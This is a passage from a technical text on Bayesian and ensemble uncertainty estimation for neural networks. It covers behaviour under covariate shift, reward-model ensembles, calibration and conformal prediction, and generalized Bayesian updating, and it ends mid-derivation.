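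The argument fails for a very wide network of rectified linear units. As shown earlier, its prior variance isn't constant, and D'Angelo and Henning found no clear relation between its kernel and distance. They tested exact inference on two clusters of points in a plane. The variance followed the clusters closely under the squared exponential kernel but not under the network's kernel. Sampling networks of moderate width with HMC gave similar results, so the approximation probably isn't the cause.

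They also trained the wide network to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. The most uncertain test digit had a much higher variance than the least uncertain picture of clothing. This shows that the two ranges overlap, but not by how much.

### Choosing a prior that gives a warning

A Bayesian can reply that the prior is at fault and that we should choose a better one. D'Angelo and Henning accept that a better prior can be found for problems with few inputs. For example, if the hidden units compute a cosine, the wide network's kernel is close to a squared exponential away from the origin, and its variance is close to the variance that a squared exponential gives.

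Agustinus Kristiadi, Matthias Hein and Philipp Hennig made a case for rectified linear units in 2020. In a classifier with two categories, the network's output usually grows in proportion to the distance t from the data, so a single network's confidence goes to 100%. If the weights have a normal posterior, the standard deviation of the output also grows in proportion to t. With mean at and standard deviation bt, the averaged probability is approximately

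$$\mathrm{logistic}\!\left(\frac{at}{\sqrt{1 + \pi b^2t^2/8}}\right)$$

which levels off at logistic(1.6a/b). For a = b, this is 83% at any large distance. That is better than 100%, but still too confident for an input unlike anything in the data. In 2021 they added infinitely many further units to the prior, which made the variance grow as t³. The probability then returns to one half.

Other methods choose the prior on the weights so that the network approximates a given Gaussian process, but only over a region of inputs that the user specifies. D'Angelo and Henning show that the approximation can fail outside this region, so the user has to anticipate the unfamiliar inputs.

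Predicting accurately can also conflict with detecting inputs unlike the training data. D'Angelo and Henning fitted periodic data with two Gaussian processes. The one with a periodic kernel had a squared error of 0.014 on held-out data, compared with 0.029 for a squared exponential kernel, though both figures had wide margins. But the periodic kernel's variance did not show where the training data were. Knowledge of how a function continues beyond the data rightly reduces the variance there, so the variance no longer distinguishes those inputs from ones near the data.

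Bayesian networks can still detect unfamiliar inputs well in particular cases. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compared five Bayesian scores with four deterministic ones, using at most 5,000 training images of digits or everyday objects. The Bayesian scores did better than their deterministic counterparts. However, the new scores proposed in the paper use the network's average outputs, so their success isn't direct evidence that epistemic uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs.

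### Noise from weights the data never tested

The predictions themselves can also become less accurate. The HMC network from the previous section was more accurate than a single trained network on ordinary photographs, but on strongly pixelated ones it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the single network.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes doesn't. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black in every image, so their value is always zero. A first-layer weight on such a pixel therefore has no effect on the likelihood, and its posterior is the same as its prior. If the corners of a test image are bright, each sampled network multiplies them by weights drawn at random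 from the prior.

Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights avoids this. It looks for the single most probable setting of the weights, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. The penalty drives any weight that doesn't affect the fit to zero, so the network ignores the corner.

In linear regression, the random weight would raise the variance but not change the average prediction, because positive and negative values cancel. In a rectified linear unit, it also changes the average, because the unit outputs 0 whenever its total input is negative. Suppose the unit's other inputs add up to 1, the corner pixel has value 3 and its weight w has a standard normal distribution. The unit outputs the larger of 0 and 1 + 3w, which averages 1.76 instead of 1. Later layers therefore receive values unlike those in training.

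The same thing happens whenever the training inputs satisfy a linear equation. Suppose two thermometers always agreed in training. The data can determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. If the thermometers later read two degrees apart, and the weights have standard normal priors, this adds a variance of 2 to the total that each first-layer unit receives. In general, if every training input satisfies Σcᵢxᵢ = c₀, and the first-layer weights wᵢ and the constant b have independent normal priors with equal variance, then the combination

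$$\sum_i c_i w_i - c_0 b$$

keeps its prior distribution. The MAP solution sets it to zero. Convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every small patch of an image, have this problem if the patches satisfy such an equation.

Izmailov and colleagues used HMC to train small Bayesian networks and compared them with a MAP solution and an ensemble of ten networks. On the convolutional network for digits, the ensemble was consistently more accurate than the Bayesian networks on corrupted images. Under added fog or brightness, one Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while the ensemble's accuracy stayed above 90%. On photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian networks were nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than the other two methods. The Bayesian networks did best on rotated, stretched or shifted digits, which mostly preserve the linear relations between pixels.

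A more direct test by Izmailov and colleagues supports the explanation. Adding noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least lowered the Bayesian network's accuracy but barely changed the MAP solution's. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally.

Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is close to a MAP solution. They are more robust here because they differ from the exact posterior.

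The proposed repair is a prior called EmpCov. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, the weights into each first-layer unit have the prior

$$w \sim N(0,\; a\Sigma + \varepsilon I)$$

where ε is small. In a direction where the inputs never varied, the prior variance is only ε, so a change in that direction adds little noise. The prior uses the inputs but not the outcomes. It made the Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles in many tests, but they still did worse than the MAP solution when the contrast of the photographs changed. For the convolutional network on digits it helped little by itself, and Izmailov and colleagues added another prior that constrains the sum of the weights.

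EmpCov in effect assumes that inputs that never varied in training don't matter. This is sensible for the corner pixels of a digit image, but with a smoke detector that never went off in training, it would remove the predictive variance an operator needs when the detector does go off.

### Benchmarks under growing corruption

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) is the best-known comparison of methods under distribution shift. It tested networks on images with increasingly severe corruption, and also on text and advertising data. Calibration generally got worse as the corruption increased, and good calibration on ordinary test data didn't guarantee it on shifted data. Temperature scaling, which corrects a network's confidence with a single factor fitted to held-out data, worked well when the shift was small but did worse than other methods as the shift grew. Deep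 ensembles did best overall, and about five members seemed to be enough.

More recent work has found networks for which ensembles help very little. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studies networks for data on connected points, such as traffic sensors along roads. The members of each ensemble converged to very similar functions. Under covariate shift, the errors grew, but the ensemble's log score was less than 3% better than a single network's. On one traffic data set, a Gaussian process with a much larger epistemic part in its predictive uncertainty had a better log score, so the agreement among the ensemble's members was not justified.

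### Variance and error in very wide models

We would want a large model's variance to match its error on familiar inputs before relying on it for unfamiliar ones. In *Asymptotics of Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation in Random Features Regression*, Baek, Berchuck and Mukherjee (2023) calculated this variance and error for a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. Only the output weights are unknown, so the posterior has an exact formula. A penalty λ sets how strongly the prior pulls these weights toward zero, and empirical Bayes sets the overall scale of the variance.

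If observations far outnumber hidden units and λ is close to zero, the average predictive variance, minus the noise, matches the squared error. Simulations suggest that this match requires more data than is available in many problems.

If hidden units far outnumber observations, whether the variance matches the error depends on ρ, the strength of the linear part of the true function relative to the nonlinear part plus noise. If ρ is below a threshold, the two match at the λ that predicts best. If ρ is above it, the best λ is zero and the variance is too large. Their formula for the threshold simplifies to the ratio of linear to nonlinear variance in functions drawn from the prior, which is about 2.75 for rectified linear units. Raising λ has the same effect as assuming more noise, so it can account for a lower ratio, but accounting for a higher one would require a negative λ, which isn't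 allowed. The intervals are therefore too wide for functions that are more nearly linear than those drawn from the prior.

The opposite error occurs when the number of hidden units equals the number of observations. As λ goes to zero, the limiting formula for the squared error grows without bound, while the limiting formula for the variance stays finite. A wide model's variance can thus be far too large or far too small even when the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, as they do here.

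### Shrinking disagreement in large networks

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, expected epistemic uncertainty to grow with the number of weights and shrink with the amount of data. They varied both and measured epistemic uncertainty by mutual information, using Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of ten networks. On handwritten digits, it shrank as the networks got wider. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was low for large networks with little training data, where they had expected a peak.

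They then used the mutual information to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers. This worked well for large networks with plenty of data. But it did worse than chance for large networks with little data and for small networks with a lot, because the unfamiliar images had lower uncertainty on average than the familiar ones.

We should not necessarily expect more weights to bring more epistemic uncertainty. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) shows that the weights can stay uncertain while the function they compute becomes certain. For example, we can replace one hidden unit by two that contribute shares c and 1 − c of its output. Every c between 0 and 1 gives the same function, so no amount of data can determine c, but uncertainty about c does not affect the predictions. Low epistemic uncertainty in a large network is therefore not necessarily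 a fault, but it is one when the members agree on a wrong prediction, as happened with the house numbers.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that a wide network already averages over many smaller ones. Such averaging reduces disagreement between ensemble members. If individual predictions have a variance of 0.04, averages of 12 networks have a variance of only 0.0033. Kirsch tested this in an explicit ensemble by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into larger and larger groups. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them shrank and became a worse guide to which images were house numbers.

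The evidence that single networks behave this way is weaker. Kirsch extracted ten subnetworks from one wide network and found that they disagreed nearly as much as a real ensemble. But their disagreement detected unfamiliar images less well than the original network's entropy did. In tests on digits, wider networks disagreed less but detected images of clothing slightly better, so the epistemic part can still rank inputs correctly even as it shrinks. Kirsch describes his results on large image classifiers as "mixed but promising" and accepts that other explanations are possible.

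Another explanation is that an ensemble's disagreement depends on the training procedure, as the previous section noted. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses linear models trained from random starting weights. If the data leave some direction undetermined, training without a penalty never changes the weights in that direction, so they keep the spread the programmer chose for the starting weights. If that spread has standard deviation α and the prior has standard deviation τ, the ensemble's variance in that direction is (α/τ)² times the correct value.

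We can compare the methods on a regression w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ where x₂ was always zero in training. The table shows the epistemic variance that w₂ adds when x₂ is 3.

| Method | Standard deviation of w₂ | Variance added at x₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, standard normal prior | 1 | 9 |
| Exact posterior, EmpCov prior with ε = 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Ensemble without a penalty, α = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
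| Ensemble with a penalty | 0 | 0 |

The training data can't show which row is right, because they contain no information about the effect of x₂.

Disagreement between language models seems to shrink gradually as the models get larger. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared models of similar size from several public families. They measured disagreement by how much pooling the models' predictions improves the log score. Disagreement doesn't reveal the error that remains after pooling, because the models share it. According to their fitted curves, a tenfold increase in size reduces disagreement by 24% to 37% and shared error by 42% to 53%. On this evidence, disagreement accounts for a larger share of the error in larger models. Shared error is harder to measure, because it depends on an estimate of how well a perfect predictor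 would do.

The models also disagreed more on specialised text such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs. A user would want this, although the increase in disagreement needn't match the increase in error.

### Fine-tuned language models

Training several large language models from scratch is expensive, so most Bayesian methods for these models apply only to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task. LoRA, a common fine-tuning technique, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. In 2023, Adam Yang, Laurence Aitchison and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation to these matrices and reported better calibration on the fine-tuning tasks. BLoB, a 2024 method, instead learns a distribution over the matrices during fine-tuning.

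These methods leave out uncertainty about the original weights. By the law of total variance, the variance of a prediction over both stages of training is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{original}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\text{fine-tuning}}\big] + \mathrm{Var}_{\text{original}}\big[\mathbb{E}_{\text{fine-tuning}}\big]$$

With one original model, we can estimate only the variance inside the first term. If the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.09, a posterior over the additional matrices will typically give a variance of about 0.01, however many samples we draw from it.

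Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this effect with small language models that shared part of their training before continuing separately. The longer the shared part, the less the models disagreed, and the decline followed a power law. They conclude that ensembles of LoRA models, and methods that describe the uncertainty around a single trained solution, miss much of the diversity of separately trained models.

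### Reward models with shared errors

The same limitation affects reward models, which developers train on human judgements to score a language model's answers. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. This training itself causes a distribution shift, because it favours unusual answers that the reward model overrates. A cautious developer might train several reward models and use the lowest score for each answer.

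Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues tested such ensembles in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Reward models that were about equally accurate on ordinary test data often gave very different scores to the answers that this training produced. Ensembles worked better than single reward models, and worked best when their members differed in original training as well as fine-tuning. This fits the later finding that models disagree less when they share more of their training. But no ensemble eliminated the problem, because all the members sometimes made the same mistake.

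Suppose every reward model overrates answers written as lists, by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between models. The lowest of five models' scores would still be about 1.8 points too high, and the lowest of a hundred would be about 1.5 points too high.

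## Checking and correcting predictive variances against data

Real outcomes can reveal errors that models share, which don't show up as disagreement between the models. The usual procedure is to set some cases aside before fitting the model, predict them, and compare the predictions with what happened.

### Interval coverage

The simplest check is to count how many held-out outcomes fall inside their 95% intervals. Suppose a model predicts the average outcome correctly at every input, but the noise has a standard deviation of 1 at half the inputs and 3 at the other half. The average noise variance is 5, so a model with a single noise variance learns a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24, and uses it everywhere.

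| Stated coverage | Quiet half | Noisy half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.8% | 38.5% | 62.7% |
| 87% | 99.9% | 74.1% | 87.0% |
| 95% | almost 100% | 85.6% | 92.8% |

With 400 held-out cases, an analyst would expect 380 outcomes inside the 95% intervals and would find about 371. The shortfall is two standard errors, which the analyst could easily dismiss as bad luck. The 87% intervals would look correct, and so would the average squared error, which equals the stated variance of 5.

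Counting the two halves separately reveals the problem, but the analyst has to know which input to split by. Sorting the cases by predicted variance doesn't help, because the model predicts the same variance for all of them. The data also run out quickly if the analyst tries every split. With 20 inputs, each divided into ten ranges, there are 19,000 ways to combine a range of one input with a range of another, and most of these groups would contain few or no held-out cases.

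### Histograms and scores

A probability integral transform histogram checks all the intervals together. For each held-out outcome, we compute the predictive probability of a value at or below it. If every predictive distribution is right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. Intervals that are too narrow produce peaks at both ends, and biased predictions produce a slope. In the example, a histogram with ten bins has 14.5% of the outcomes in each of the two middle bins instead of 10%, because the quiet half has many small errors.

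The histogram averages over all inputs, so it can be flat even when the intervals are too narrow for some of them. If the modeller replaces the normal noise with an equal mixture of the two true noise distributions and uses that mixture at every input, the histogram is exactly flat. The 95% intervals then extend 4.93 either side of the prediction and contain 95% of outcomes overall, but only 90% in the noisy half.

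Proper scoring rules reward a model for distinguishing the halves. The negative log density of the outcomes averages 2.22 for the model that uses a standard deviation of √5 everywhere and 1.97 for one that uses 1 and 3 in the correct halves. But no fixed threshold defines a good score, so 2.22 looks bad only when compared with 1.97. A score also mixes errors in the prediction with errors in the variance. If the noise variance is 1, a model that predicts the average outcome perfectly but has a predictive variance of 4 gets the same average log score as a model with a mean squared error of 1.89 and a predictive variance that matches it.

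With yes-or-no outcomes, scoring one case at a time can't test epistemic uncertainty. In the earlier example, Anna is sure that the chance of rain is 50%, and Ben thinks it is either 1% or 99%. Both announce 50%, so they get the same score whatever the weather. To separate them, we would need joint forecasts for several days with the same unknown chance of rain. For two such days, Anna puts the probability of rain on both at 25%, while Ben puts it at 49%.

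### Checks that simulate data

A posterior predictive check tests whether the fitted model could have produced the data. We draw parameters from the posterior, simulate a new data set from each draw, and compare some feature of the simulated data with the same feature of the real data. In an earlier section, the counts 0, 0, 0 and 44 gave the same predictive variance as four counts of 11. Under the fitted Poisson model, the chance that any of four simulated counts reaches 44 is less than one in a hundred billion, so a check on the largest count rejects the model.

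The choice of feature matters because the check uses the same data for fitting and testing. If we estimate an average with a flat prior and then check the average, about half the simulated averages exceed the real one in every data set, however wrong the model is. Cai and colleagues mention methods that adjust such checks so that their p-values are uniform when the model is right, but they also mention a suggestion that uniformity isn't necessarily desirable for this purpose.

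Simulation-based calibration tests the computation instead of the model. It has four steps:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set from the likelihood with that value.
3. Run the posterior computation on the simulated data.
4. Record the share of posterior draws that lie below the value from step 1.

If the computation is exact, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many repetitions, because posteriors are calibrated on average over the prior. The check doesn't use the real data, so the operator's model would pass even if it assumed a gauge variance of 1 when the true variance is 4, since the simulated gauge also has a variance of 1. A faulty program that ignores the data and always returns the prior would also pass, because a draw from the prior is equally likely to fall anywhere among other draws from the prior.

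Cai and colleagues used the test to correct a variational approximation for a textbook model of effects in eight schools. They calculated from 1,000 simulated data sets that the intervals for the average effect should be about 2.5 times as wide. After this correction, the 95% intervals contained the true value 95.8% of the time and the 50% intervals 50.5% of the time. Doubling the width would not have been enough, because the approximate posteriors were also off-centre by an amount that varied between data sets.

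Such a factor applies to only one quantity. In the earlier two-parameter example, mean-field inference gave each parameter a variance of 0.19 instead of 1, and widening their intervals by a factor of 2.3 would correct that. The same factor would make the interval for the difference between the parameters more than three times too wide.

### Checking each patient's posterior

A doctor who predicts a patient's risk of death faces the same difficulty as in the example of Anna and Ben. In *Progression to the mean*, Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026) fit risk models to data from a heart attack trial and give the example of Sam, a 61-year-old patient. With a flat prior, his risk of dying within 30 days has a posterior mean of 3.6% and a 95% credible interval of 1.1% to 8.5%. Neither his death nor his survival would show whether the interval was right.

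Sadatsafavi and Riley therefore simulated patients whose true risks they knew. They ran 4,500 simulations, varying the number of predictors, how common the outcome was, and the number of events (such as deaths) per predictor. Most of the models used a Laplace approximation. For each patient, they checked whether the 95% credible interval contained the true risk, and where in the posterior the true risk fell.

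| Prior and computation | Coverage, 2.5 events per predictor | Coverage, 10 events per predictor | True risks below the posterior median, 2.5 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Laplace | 94.5% | 94.8% | 41.5% |
| Jeffreys (mild shrinkage), Laplace | 95.5% | 95.2% | 51.8% |
| Log-F (shrinkage set by the user), Laplace | 95.4% | 95.2% | 43.4% |
| Ridge (shrinkage learned from data), Laplace | 91.9% | 93.2% | 52.9% |
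| Ridge, Markov chain sampling | 95.0% | 95.1% | 46.1% |

Coverage is close to 95% for every method except the approximate ridge. Sampling from a similar ridge model gives 95% coverage, which suggests that the approximation, rather than the type of prior, caused the discrepancy. The last column shows that with a flat prior and few events, 58.5% of true risks were above the posterior median, so the posteriors tended to be too low even though their intervals had nearly the right coverage.

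These figures are averages over simulations, and the results varied widely between them. For the approximate ridge with 2.5 events per predictor, the standard deviation was 13 percentage points.

When the fitted model had the wrong form, Sadatsafavi and Riley compared its posterior with the pseudo-true risk, which is the risk that the best model of that form would give. An interval could therefore count as correct while missing the patient's actual risk. The results support the intervals as measures of sampling error, but they don't test whether the intervals allow for a wrong model.

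Sadatsafavi and Riley show that the expected benefit of treatment depends only on the posterior mean of the risk, so the width of the interval doesn't affect the decision whether to treat. In the real trial data, with 250 patients, a Jeffreys prior and a treatment threshold of 2%, averaging over the posterior improved decisions as much as adding 77 patients to a model that used only the best-fit coefficients. In the simulated data, however, averaging made decisions slightly worse at the highest threshold they tried.

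### Recalibration

If held-out outcomes show that the stated probabilities are wrong, we can use the same outcomes to correct the probabilities. A simple method is to divide each error by its stated standard deviation, take the root mean square of the results, and multiply every stated standard deviation by that factor. In the example with quiet and noisy inputs, the factor is 1, so the standard deviations don't change.

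A more flexible method uses the probabilities from the histogram. Let F(y | x) be the predictive probability of an outcome at or below y, and let R(p) be the share of held-out cases for which this probability was at most p. The corrected prediction is

$$F_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = R\big(F(y \mid x)\big)$$

If 30% of outcomes fell below the model's 20% point, the correction relabels that point as the 30% point. As the number of held-out cases grows, the corrected probabilities converge to the overall frequencies observed in future cases from the same source.

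In the example, the corrected distribution is the same mixture that gave a flat histogram. The 95% intervals widen from ±4.38 to ±4.93. Overall coverage rises from 92.8% to 95%, but coverage in the noisy half rises only from 85.6% to 90%, and the intervals in the quiet half, which were already too wide, become wider. To fix both halves, the analyst would have to recalibrate them separately, which again requires knowing where to split the data.

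### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee for a finite number of held-out cases. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a version for Bayesian models that works as follows:

1. Fit the model to the training data.
2. For each of n held-out calibration cases, compute a score that measures how badly the outcome fits the prediction, such as minus its posterior predictive density.
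3. For 95% coverage, sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new input, report every outcome whose score is no larger than that threshold.

With 19 calibration cases, the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores. The new outcome falls outside the reported set only if its score is the largest of all 20. If the 20 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, each has the same chance of having the largest score. The new outcome is therefore missed at most one time in 20. In general, for a set C that aims at coverage 1 − α,

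$$P\big(y_{\text{new}} \in C(x_{\text{new}})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The argument doesn't use the prior or the likelihood, so the guarantee holds even if the model is wrong, although a wrong model can make the sets very wide.

The coverage probability is an average over both new inputs and calibration sets. With 100 calibration cases, long-run coverage varies from one calibration set to another with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. In the example with two noise levels, the model that uses a standard deviation of √5 everywhere would again have intervals of about ±4.93, which contain 90% of outcomes in the noisy half. Barber and colleagues' result implies that no choice of score could guarantee 95% coverage at every value of a continuous input with intervals of useful width.

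The choice of score determines how coverage is distributed. Even if the model knows both noise levels exactly, using the predictive density as the score gives about 98% coverage in the quiet half and 92% in the noisy half. This keeps the average width down, because an interval in the noisy half must grow three times as much as one in the quiet half to gain the same coverage. Dividing each error by its standard deviation instead gives 95% coverage in both halves, with intervals about 3% wider on average. Peter Hoff proved that density scores give the smallest sets on average when the model and prior are right, so they suit someone with that goal, but not someone who wants equally reliable coverage for every patient.

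### Conformal Bayes without a separate calibration set

Setting data aside leaves less for fitting the model, which is a problem when there are few cases. Full conformal prediction avoids this by adding the new case to the data with each candidate outcome in turn, refitting the model, and keeping the candidate if it fits well enough compared with the real outcomes. With 100 candidates, each prediction requires 100 refits.

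Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, found a shortcut. Adding one case to the data multiplies the posterior by that case's likelihood, so the existing posterior draws θ₁, ..., θ_T can stand in for a refit if we reweight them. For a candidate y at the new input x∗, the predictive density of observation i becomes approximately

$$\frac{\sum_t p(y \mid x_*, \theta_t)\; p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta_t)}{\sum_t p(y \mid x_*, \theta_t)}$$

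Fong and Holmes tested the method on records of 442 diabetes patients, aiming for 80% coverage. With a reasonable prior on the noise, the Bayesian intervals contained 80.6% of held-out outcomes and the conformal intervals 80.8%, at nearly the same width. They then used a prior that forced the noise to be too small. Bayesian coverage fell to 56.3%, while the conformal intervals stayed the same width and had 80.9% coverage. Computing the conformal intervals added less than a second to the more than 20 seconds it took to draw the posterior samples. Fong and Holmes suggest reporting both intervals, since a large difference between them is an informal sign that the model is wrong.

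Prediction sets with the correct coverage aren't always the most useful. On a data set of breast tumours, the Bayesian sets of possible diagnoses contained the right one 99.0% of the time, well above the 80% target. The conformal sets brought coverage down to 81.2%, but they contained only 0.81 diagnoses on average. At least 19% of them were therefore empty, so a doctor would surely prefer the Bayesian sets.

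When data fall into known groups, Fong and Holmes rank the scores within each group, which gives a separate guarantee for each. They simulated five groups with different noise levels and fitted a model that assumed one level for all of them. The Bayesian intervals, again with a target of 80%, had 83.0% coverage overall but between 52.2% and 100% in individual groups. The conformal intervals had between 78.6% and 83.6% coverage in each group. They were twice as wide as the Bayesian intervals in the noisiest group and a third as wide in the quietest. The method depends on knowing which group each case belongs to and having enough cases in each group.

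### Gaussian processes and shifted data

A Gaussian process has a formula for its predictive density, which makes conformal scores easy to compute. But Fong and Holmes warn that full conformal prediction loses its guarantee if the user tunes hyperparameters on the observed cases alone, because the new case is then treated differently from the rest. To avoid this, an analyst can put a prior on a hyperparameter such as the length scale, or tune it and use a separate calibration set.

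The other complication arises when the process has no noise. It then passes exactly through every observation, including any candidate outcome we add to the data, whatever its value. According to *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025), this makes the predictive density undefined, and the remedy is to leave each case out of the data when computing its score.

Conformal prediction can't correct how a Gaussian process's variance differs from one input to another. If the score is the error divided by the predictive standard deviation, the correction multiplies every standard deviation by the same factor. If the process has flattened a sharp, narrow peak, as it did earlier with the tuned squared exponential kernel, the intervals there can still miss the true values, because few calibration cases lie near the peak and they hardly affect the factor.

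Under distribution shift, calibration cases and new cases are no longer exchangeable. For example, the line of slope 1.8 fitted earlier to y = x² has intervals of about ±2.3 when calibrated at inputs 1 and 2. At x = 10, its interval runs from 15.7 to 20.3, but the outcomes average 100.

The guarantee still holds when the data shift between training and calibration, but the intervals may be needlessly wide. Ashouritaklimi, Cortinovis and Caron (2026), in *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction*, study this case, in which a model trained on old data is applied to new data and the user has some labelled examples of the new kind. If the shift makes every prediction 10 too low and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, scoring cases by the size of their errors gives intervals about 23 wide. Subtracting the average error first narrows them to about 4. With only a few calibration cases, however,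 the average error is uncertain, and subtracting it can widen the intervals when there was no bias to remove.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues use the data to choose between these two scores by putting a prior on the bias, centred on zero. With the usual normal prior, a large bias can make the intervals arbitrarily wide. They instead use a heavy-tailed prior, which loses its influence when the data contradict it, and prove that the score then approaches the one that subtracts the average error. On tabular and image data, they report much narrower intervals than existing methods under this kind of shift, and intervals of competitive width without it.

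Related work combines conformal prediction with richer Bayesian methods, such as Bayesian model averaging in *CBMA* (2025). All these methods still need labelled cases exchangeable with the ones to be predicted, so the hospital with a new scanner would first have to collect confirmed diagnoses for some of its new images.

### Predicting the errors directly

Another way to use held-out errors is to learn where they are large. In direct epistemic uncertainty prediction (DEUP), the method mentioned earlier, Lahlou and colleagues train a second model on the main model's held-out losses. If e(x) is the predicted loss and a(x) an estimate of the noise variance, the epistemic uncertainty under squared error is

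$$u(x) = e(x) - a(x)$$

They estimate a(x) from repeated measurements at the same input where these exist. Otherwise they set it to zero, which makes u(x) an overestimate.

Since e(x) comes from real errors, it includes bias. For the line with slope 1.8, the average squared error is 1.64 at input 1 and 1.16 at input 2. Subtracting the noise variance of 1 gives 0.64 and 0.16, the squared distances between the line and the curve. The posterior variance does not include these squared distances.

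Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, show that if a second model predicts the main model's losses better than the main model's own uncertainty does, the main model must be miscalibrated in some group of cases that an algorithm can identify. The converse also holds. In the example with two noise levels, the main model predicts a squared error of 5 everywhere, while a second model would learn to predict 1 in one half and 9 in the other. Training a loss predictor is therefore an automatic way to look for splits that an analyst might not think of. The same result implies that it is no easier than checking calibration in all such groups.

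Lahlou and colleagues mainly have in mind tasks where an algorithm keeps choosing new cases to measure. The main model's error on each new case can be measured before the case joins the training data. Because the main model keeps changing, they also give the second model other information about each input, such as the density of the training data there and the main model's own variance. On a ten-dimensional test function with many local peaks, a search guided by a Gaussian process's variance got stuck, while one guided by the corrected variance consistently found the highest peak. They ran each search only three times.

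They also tried the method on unfamiliar images. To get suitable errors, they trained the main model without some categories of photograph and recorded its errors on those categories. They then tested on house numbers, which neither model had seen. The rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was 0.43, compared with 0.38 for a deep ensemble. The two methods were equally good at telling house numbers from ordinary photographs. The improvement in correlation is modest, and it depends on the omitted photographs causing errors similar to those that house numbers cause.

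Without measured errors from the relevant region, the second model is also extrapolating. In the straight-line example, a line fitted through the two values of 0.64 and 0.16 and extended to x = 10 predicts a squared error of −3.7, which is impossible. The actual value is about 6,700.

### Inputs nobody has sampled

The same limit applies to every check and correction that uses held-out data. Data from inputs between 0 and 3 can't be used to distinguish y = x² from a function that equals x² up to 3 and stays at 9 beyond it. Every histogram, score and conformal threshold is the same for both functions, although they differ by 91 at x = 10.

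Held-out data can put an upper bound on how common such inputs are, if future cases come from the same source. If some kind of patient makes up 1% of cases, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains none of them is about 5%. A hospital that has checked 300 patients can be fairly confident that any particular kind of patient missing from its sample is rarer than about 1 in 100. A group that rare can lower overall coverage by at most one percentage point, but coverage within the group could be zero.

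If the source changes, even this limit no longer holds. The hospital can tell from a new scanner's images that the inputs look different, but it needs diagnoses to check whether the model's variances are right for them. Until it has them, its confidence in the variances has to come from knowledge of the scanners and the disease.

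## Changing Bayes' rule for models known to be wrong

Conformal prediction corrects a model's prediction intervals without changing its posterior. Some statisticians instead change the rule for computing the posterior. To see why that might be legitimate, we first ask what an ordinary posterior probability means when the modeller already knows that every candidate model is false.

### The probability of a false model

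The section on model averaging described two models of a coin, one that gives heads a 60% chance and one that gives it 40%. After 506 heads in 1,000 tosses, the probability of the 60% model had risen from one half to 99.2%. If we are sure that the coin is nearly fair, 99.2% can't be our probability that the 60% model is true.

The philosopher Olav Vassend named this the interpretive problem in 2019. Jan Sprenger, another philosopher, treats the probabilities in a Bayesian analysis as suppositional. In his view, 99.2% is how confident we should be in the 60% model if we supposed that one of the two models was true. This interpretation makes the calculation correct, but it doesn't explain why anyone should act on a supposition they reject.

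Vassend has argued for aiming at closeness to the truth. A model's probability could then be the probability that it is the closest one on the list, which Bayes' rule doesn't calculate. The 60% model is closer in KL divergence whenever the coin's real chance of heads is above one half. With a flat prior on that chance, the probability that it is above one half given the tosses is about 65%, whereas Bayes' rule gives the 60% model a probability of 99.2%.

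In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2013), Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi treat a model as a conjecture, and they don't interpret its posterior probability as a measure of belief in it. The analyst uses Bayes' rule to work out the model's consequences, checks them against the data, and revises the model if it fails. Under the 60% model we would expect 600 heads with a standard deviation of 15.5, so 506 is six standard deviations too low. The 40% model fails just as badly, and Gelman and Shalizi would discard both. This is good advice for anyone who can build a better model, but people who model groundwater or the climate often can't.

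### The posterior as a compromise

In 2016, Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker gave an answer that doesn't need a true model. They started from the fact that the posterior solves a minimisation problem. Among all distributions q over the parameters, it is the one that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\big[-\log p(y \mid \theta)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\theta)\big)$$

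The first term is a penalty for putting probability on parameters that predicted the data badly. The second is a penalty for moving away from the prior. To check the claim, we can combine the two terms:

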